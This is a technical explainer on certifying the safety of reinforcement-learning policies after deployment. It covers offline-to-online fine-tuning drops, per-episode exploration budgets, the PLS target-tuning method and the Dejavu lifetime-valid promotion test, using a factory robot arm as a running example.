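Calculating such a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that relied on a learned safety score still allowed some violations. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. This second filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and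 the final policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter.

The theorem describes what training can eventually achieve. It gives no figure for how well a particular policy will perform when it first runs, and it assumes that the filter is accurate on the real machine.

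## Does the guarantee survive later updates?

Each bound described so far applies to one fixed policy. Suppose the arm's candidate has passed its test with a lower bound of 93.5% and starts work on the line. If the program keeps learning there, its first update produces a different policy, and the bound still applies only to the old one. Part of the guarantee carries over if the update is small. As with a safety filter, an update that changes each decision with probability at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the success rate by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{20}$. The guaranteed success rate therefore stays above the owner's 90% only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1 in 560.

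### The drop when learning starts

Policies trained offline often get worse before they improve when they start learning online. Nakamoto and colleagues gave an influential explanation in their 2023 paper on an algorithm called Cal-QL. Pessimistic training pushes estimated values down, sometimes far below the real returns. Suppose a robot arm has a good grip that succeeds 95% of the time but has an estimated value of 50%, and a poor grip that succeeds 70% of the time but has an estimated value of 40%. The ranking is correct, so the policy works well on its first run. Then the arm tries the poor grip a few times, and that grip's estimate rises to 70%. If the good grip's estimate hasn't caught up by then, the policy switches to the poor grip.

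Cal-QL stops lowering its value estimates once they reach the value of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. In this example that limit would be 90%, so trying the poor grip would lower the grip's estimate instead of raising it.

Later experiments suggest that this doesn't fully solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), policies that started with Cal-QL ended up worse in every environment than those that started with two other methods. Fine-tuning with IQL, one of those two methods, lowered performance in most of the environments. On Hopper, performance fell drastically at first but was above its starting level after a million steps. For the arm, a million steps would be 50,000 episodes, or almost four weeks at 47 seconds each.

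Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure the drop. Let $J_{\text{off}}$ be the performance of the offline-trained policy or of the dataset, whichever is higher, and let $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_N$ be the policies that fine-tuning produces. Then

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J_{\text{off}} + \underbrace{\big(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J_{\text{off}}\big)}_{\text{worst drop}} + \underbrace{\big(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\big)}_{\text{range}}.$$

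If the arm starts at 93%, falls to 70% and later reaches 97%, the worst drop is 23 points and the range is 27 points. Papers that report only the 97% leave out the drop, which is what causes broken parts.

Li and colleagues ran 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method, each with ten random seeds. They predicted that fine-tuning works best when it stays close to the better of its two starting points, the pretrained policy or the dataset. The prediction held in 45 cases, and the opposite was true in three. But when the policy and the dataset performed about equally well, the prediction held in only two of eight cases. The factory is probably in this group, because its candidate is only slightly better than the baseline. Li and colleagues traced the failures to the Q-function, whose errors on the old data exploded and whose values diverged.

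Some of the methods that learn fastest are unsuitable for a first run. RLPD, one of those in the study, keeps the dataset but starts from a randomly initialised network. On one robot-hand task it far outperformed a method that kept the pretrained policy, but on an assembly line its first episodes would be close to random.

Several recent methods try to reduce the drop. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) attributes the drop to the difference between the old data and the data the robot collects once it is running. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function for the online phase and trains it before fine-tuning begins, because an untrained one would disrupt the policy early on.

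*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prepares a pool of policies offline, from cautious to bold. In its experiments, cautious policies did better when the task stayed the same, and bold ones did better when it changed. During fine-tuning, a bandit algorithm picks one policy at every step. Certifying each policy wouldn't certify the combination, because switching between policies within an episode can lead to states that none of them would reach alone.

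### Exploring within a loss budget

One can limit the drop instead of hoping it will be small. An older rule, *conservative exploration*, requires the learner's average return over all episodes so far to stay close to the baseline's. Earlier successes can therefore offset later failures. If the arm matches the baseline for 1,000 episodes, it will have about 900 successes, and a 1% allowance lets it fall nine successes short of the baseline. It could then fail ten episodes in a row, where the baseline would have succeeded in about nine, which is plainly unacceptable if each episode is a patient's treatment.

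Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first presented as *Mind the Gap*, set a separate budget $\eta$ for every episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following must hold at every step $t$ of every episode:

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\big\{V^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau)-Q^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\;0\big\}\;\le\;\eta.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the baseline, $V^{\bar\pi}$ is its expected return from the current state, and $Q^{\bar\pi}$ is its Q-function. If the baseline would succeed 90% of the time from a position, and trying a new movement first would lower that to 88%, the movement uses up 0.02 of the budget. Because of the maximum, a good action later in the episode can't restore any of the budget. The algorithm relearns the baseline after every episode from all the data so far, so the standard rises as the algorithm learns.

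The algorithm keeps a cautious running estimate of how much of its budget it has used. It follows an exploring policy until the estimate passes $\eta/2$, then switches to the baseline. If exploration always began at the start of an episode, the budget would run out before the later states came up, and the algorithm would never learn about them. So it stores the state where it stopped exploring, follows the baseline in the next episode until it reaches that state again, and resumes exploring there. It then joins these exploratory pieces into the equivalent of one fully exploratory episode. A smaller budget means more pieces, and the corresponding term in the total regret bound is proportional to $1/\eta$.

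The proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that every policy can get from any state to any other within half an episode on average, which rules out tasks where a part can break permanently. The second is that no single action lowers the expected return by more than $\eta/2$. On the assembly line, a movement that cracks the housing reduces the chance of success from 90% to zero, so $\eta$ would have to be at least 1.8. No episode can lose more than 1, so a limit that high would have no effect. The method suits tasks where individual mistakes are small and accumulate.

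Xu and colleagues tested it on a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, where the policy chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The method learned about as fast as an unconstrained algorithm and one that used the older averaging rule. It stayed within the budget most of the time, while the other two exceeded it far more often.

A second simulation, of HIV treatment, had continuous states, which the proof doesn't cover. The new method's best return over 1,000 episodes was 3.84 million with a budget of 40, 3.72 million with a budget of 60 and 3.78 million with a budget of 100. The cautious offline algorithm CQL had 3.75 million, so the new method's advantage over it is uncertain. The evidence is clearer that the new method broke the exploration constraint much less often than ordinary Q-learning.

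### Adjusting two numbers

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the network fixed after deployment and tune only a few of its inputs. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). PLS trains a network offline to imitate recorded episodes, with each episode's total reward and total safety cost as inputs. At run time, an engineer enters a target reward and a target cost, and the network produces actions typical of episodes with those totals.

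The network often misses its targets. The actual cost was well above the target on some tasks and well below it on others. PLS therefore learns how results depend on targets by running the policy. It models this relationship with *Gaussian processes*, which give a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every pair of targets. PLS starts from a pair already known to be safe and tries another only if an upper bound on its cost is within the limit.

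Suppose the limit is 20, the upper bound at one pair of targets is 15, and the actual cost can rise by at most 0.5 for each unit of change in the targets. PLS may then try pairs up to 10 units away. Each trial narrows the uncertainty and can allow PLS to try new pairs.

The number of trials has no fixed limit, so the margin has to grow. At trial $j$ the upper bound is the predicted cost plus

$$\sqrt{2\ln\!\big(|Z|\,j^2\pi^2/(6\Delta)\big)}$$

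standard deviations, where $|Z|$ is the number of possible pairs and $\Delta$ is the permitted probability of ever trying an unsafe one. With 100 pairs and $\Delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.0 standard deviations at the first trial and 5.9 at the hundredth. Each trial gets a share of $\Delta$ proportional to $1/j^2$, and these shares add up to $\Delta$ even if the trials never stop.

In nine simulated tasks, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task. The same kind of network with fixed, untuned targets exceeded the limit on two tasks, once by a factor of 2.2. On both, tuning the targets brought the cost within the limit and reduced the reward only slightly.

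Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few deployments may still be unsafe, since the guarantee is probabilistic and the Gaussian processes may not fit well. They also consider a safe starting pair easy to find by choosing low targets, but in their own results a low target cost doesn't always produce a low actual cost. PLS therefore needs separate evidence that its first run will be safe, such as a bound computed from past data. Tuning can also only find the best behaviour that the frozen network can already produce.

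### Replacing one fixed policy with another

Many owners would never let a program modify itself on a working machine, but would approve a fixed policy, use it for a while, and then consider a successor. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how many such replacements are needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features and that each policy collects a large but reasonable number $N$ of episodes. In the worst case, the number of replacements grows in proportion to $dH$ if every policy is deterministic, where $H$ is the length of an episode, and in proportion to $H/\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil$ if policies can be randomized. With 20 features, 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes per policy, this gives 400 replacements in the first case and four in the second, ignoring constants.

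A policy can't explore the late stages of a task well until earlier data have shown how to reach them. For example, if a medical treatment fails at its second stage, few patients will continue to the third, so doctors will learn little about that stage.

An owner who allows only one round of data collection may get no guaranteed improvement. Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for the single data-collecting policy with the largest guaranteed benefit in *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the current policy is already optimal in some environment that fits the data, no other policy can improve on it there, so the guaranteed benefit is about zero whichever data-collecting policy is used. They suggest leaving such environments out when planning what data to collect, then guarding against a worse policy when choosing the final one.

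An owner should expect to replace the policy repeatedly. With high-confidence policy improvement, each additional test adds to the risk of approving an unsafe policy.

### Dejavu

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method called Dejavu that limits the total risk over any number of replacements. It guarantees a limit on expected cost, not reward, and the cost can be anything an engineer can measure. If the arm incurs a cost of 1 for each failed episode, a limit of 0.1 is equivalent to the owner's 90% requirement.

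The process works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in a simulator, starting from the current baseline and penalising large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Run the baseline on the real machine and record its trajectories in batches.
3. Reweight the recorded costs to estimate what the candidate's cost would have been, and compute an upper confidence bound after each batch.
4. Promote the candidate as soon as the bound is within the limit. Refuse it if the data budget runs out or if success within that budget looks unlikely.
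5. After a promotion, the candidate becomes the new baseline and recording starts again from nothing. After a refusal, keep the baseline and its data, and train another candidate.

The candidate doesn't act on the real machine until it has passed the test. The test uses no simulated data, so a bad simulator can produce bad candidates but can't make them pass more often than the guarantee allows.

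For each trajectory, Dejavu computes

$$X(\tau) = \sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min\big(\rho_{0:t},\,\rho_{\max}\big)\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\rho_{0:t}$ is the importance weight of the actions up to that step, and $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap on the weight. A betting confidence sequence turns these values into an upper bound that is valid at every sample size, so the owner may check it after every batch. If recording stops before an episode ends, the method adds the largest cost that could still follow.

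Capping large weights lowers the estimate, which is safe for a lower bound on reward but can make a candidate's cost look lower than it is. The theorem therefore assumes that no weight exceeds $\rho_{\max}$, and the penalty for departing from the baseline helps keep the weights small.

### Dividing the error over unlimited tests

The owner sets a lifetime budget $\alpha$ for the probability of ever promoting an unsafe policy. A simple way to divide it is to give test number $k$, counting from zero, the share

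$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.075$, the first test gets 0.0375, the second 0.0125 and the third 0.00625. All the shares add up to exactly 0.075, because $\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)} = \frac{1}{k+1}-\frac{1}{k+2}$ and everything but the first term cancels. The drawback is that later tests become very strict, with the tenth getting less than 0.0007.

Dejavu gets some of the budget back when a test promotes a candidate. If the candidate is safe, the test has made no mistake, so the next test can reuse its share of the budget. If the candidate is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed and later errors can't make it fail again, so the proof only has to count risk up to the first wrong promotion. A test that refuses a candidate uses up its share, because the candidate may have been unsafe and the test might have promoted it.

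Dejavu also holds back part of each new share for further tests on the same baseline, in case it refuses the first candidate. This makes its first test stricter than under the simple schedule:

| Test | Simple schedule | Dejavu, if it promotes every candidate | Dejavu, if it refuses every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 3.18% | 0.31% |
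| 4 | 0.38% | 3.48% | 0.16% |

With each consecutive promotion, the level rises towards 4.8%. It drops quickly after repeated refusals, so submitting weak candidates is counterproductive.

### How much data a promotion takes

Let $w$ be the largest value $X$ can take, $\ell$ the cost limit, and $s$ the *slack*, the amount by which the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. If every recording covers a full episode, Tangri and Calliess's result implies that the average number of trajectories before a promotion is at least

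$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\cdot\frac{w-\ell}{s}.$$

Suppose costs are at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so an episode's discounted cost can't exceed 100. If weights can reach 5, $X$ ranges up to 500. If the limit is 25 and the candidate's true expected cost is 20, the slack is 5. At a level of 0.0375, the test needs at least $2 \times 3.28 \times 475/5$, or about 620 trajectories on average. At 0.01875, the level of Dejavu's first test, the minimum is about 760. If the results vary a lot, a second term in the theorem can raise the minimum further.

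Collecting 620 trajectories takes about eight hours for a robot arm with 47-second episodes, 20 months for a server room with one-day episodes, and more than six centuries for a chiller plant with one-year episodes.

Simulator quality affects the time by changing the slack. If the simulator is too optimistic and the candidate's real cost is 24, the slack is only 1 and the minimum rises to about 3,100 trajectories. If the real cost is 26, the candidate is unsafe and can pass only if the confidence bound fails.

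A doubly robust estimate might reduce the variance, but Tangri and Calliess decided against it. Its values can range from −500 to 1,000 in this example, which would raise the minimum number of trajectories from about 620 to 1,280.

Repeated testing can greatly reduce the data that a large change requires. In the earlier example, the baseline chose between two movements with equal probability and the bold candidate chose its preferred one 90% of the time, so weights could reach 127,000. Suppose the candidate fails in 5% of episodes and the limit is 10%. Testing it directly would take at least 20 million episodes. The factory could instead move there in four promotions, assuming that each new policy also fails 5% of the time:

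| Probability of the preferred movement | Largest weight | Minimum average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 38 | 6,100 |
| 60% to 70% | 22 | 3,100 |
| 70% to 80% | 14 | 2,000 |
| 80% to 90% | 11 | 1,400 |

The total is at least 12,600 episodes, or about a week of operation. Each new baseline collects data closer to where the next candidate will go. The lifetime budget covers all four promotions.

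### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. HalfCheetahVelocity rewards a simulated robot for running fast but penalizes it for exceeding a speed limit. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard regions. IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares to avoid. They used a second simulator in place of the real machine and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. In HalfCheetahVelocity, for example, the "real" robot's motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training.

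They compared Dejavu with three other methods, running each with 20 random seeds. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) learns directly in the "real" environment and limits how badly each update can violate the constraint. SPiDR trains in many randomised simulators and penalises actions whose outcomes differ between simulators, then deploys every new policy without testing it. The third was high-confidence policy improvement, a 2015 method by Thomas and colleagues.

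| Method | Costs in the "real" environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Often above the limit | Highest |
| SPiDR | Within the limit | Lower than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Within the limit | Hardly improved |
| Dejavu | Within its lifetime guarantee | Highest of the three safe methods |

SPiDR used no "real" data for training, while Dejavu used about 9.6 million steps of it on HalfCheetahVelocity. But SPiDR still needed the "real" environment to tune its penalty for each task. Tangri and Calliess tried four or five settings, each in three versions of that environment, and preferred those that least often deployed an unsafe policy. On a physical machine, that tuning would mean running the unsafe policies. Tangri and Calliess chose Dejavu's penalty and weight cap on a separate benchmark.

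The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement is less clear. That method trained its candidates on a small amount of "real" data, while Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better candidates from that of a more efficient test.

Twenty seeds are also too few to check the guarantee itself, which allowed a total failure probability of 10% (7.5% for the promotions and 2.5% for the initial policy). Even 20 runs with no unsafe policy would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

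### When the lifetime guarantee applies

The guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the cap, but some did in the experiments. The capped weights would average exactly 1 if the cap never took effect, but they averaged 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake. If the average on HalfCheetahVelocity were 0.80 at every step, the cost estimate could leave out a discounted cost of up to 20, when the limit was 5. The actual error may have been much smaller, and separate evaluations of the promoted policies supported the guarantee. An owner without such evaluations would have to raise the cap and collect more data.

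Dejavu also needs a baseline that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. This applies to every policy in the series, because each one generates the data used to test its successor. If a promoted policy became fully deterministic, the series would end. The owner therefore has to accept some randomness in the machine's actions permanently, even when the best action is clear.

The current baseline's data must not influence the candidates. If an engineer sees a candidate fail and uses the new records to correct the simulator before the next promotion, the guarantee becomes invalid. Likewise, the factory's log of 100,000 episodes can serve for the first test only if nobody used it to build the simulator.

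"Lifetime" refers to the number of updates, not to changes in the world. The theorem assumes independent episodes, a fixed distribution of starting states and a machine whose behaviour never changes. If the factory switches parts suppliers after the third promotion, the policy then in use may exceed the limit even though every test was correct. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and plants that run without resets to future work, and they haven't yet tested Dejavu on physical hardware.
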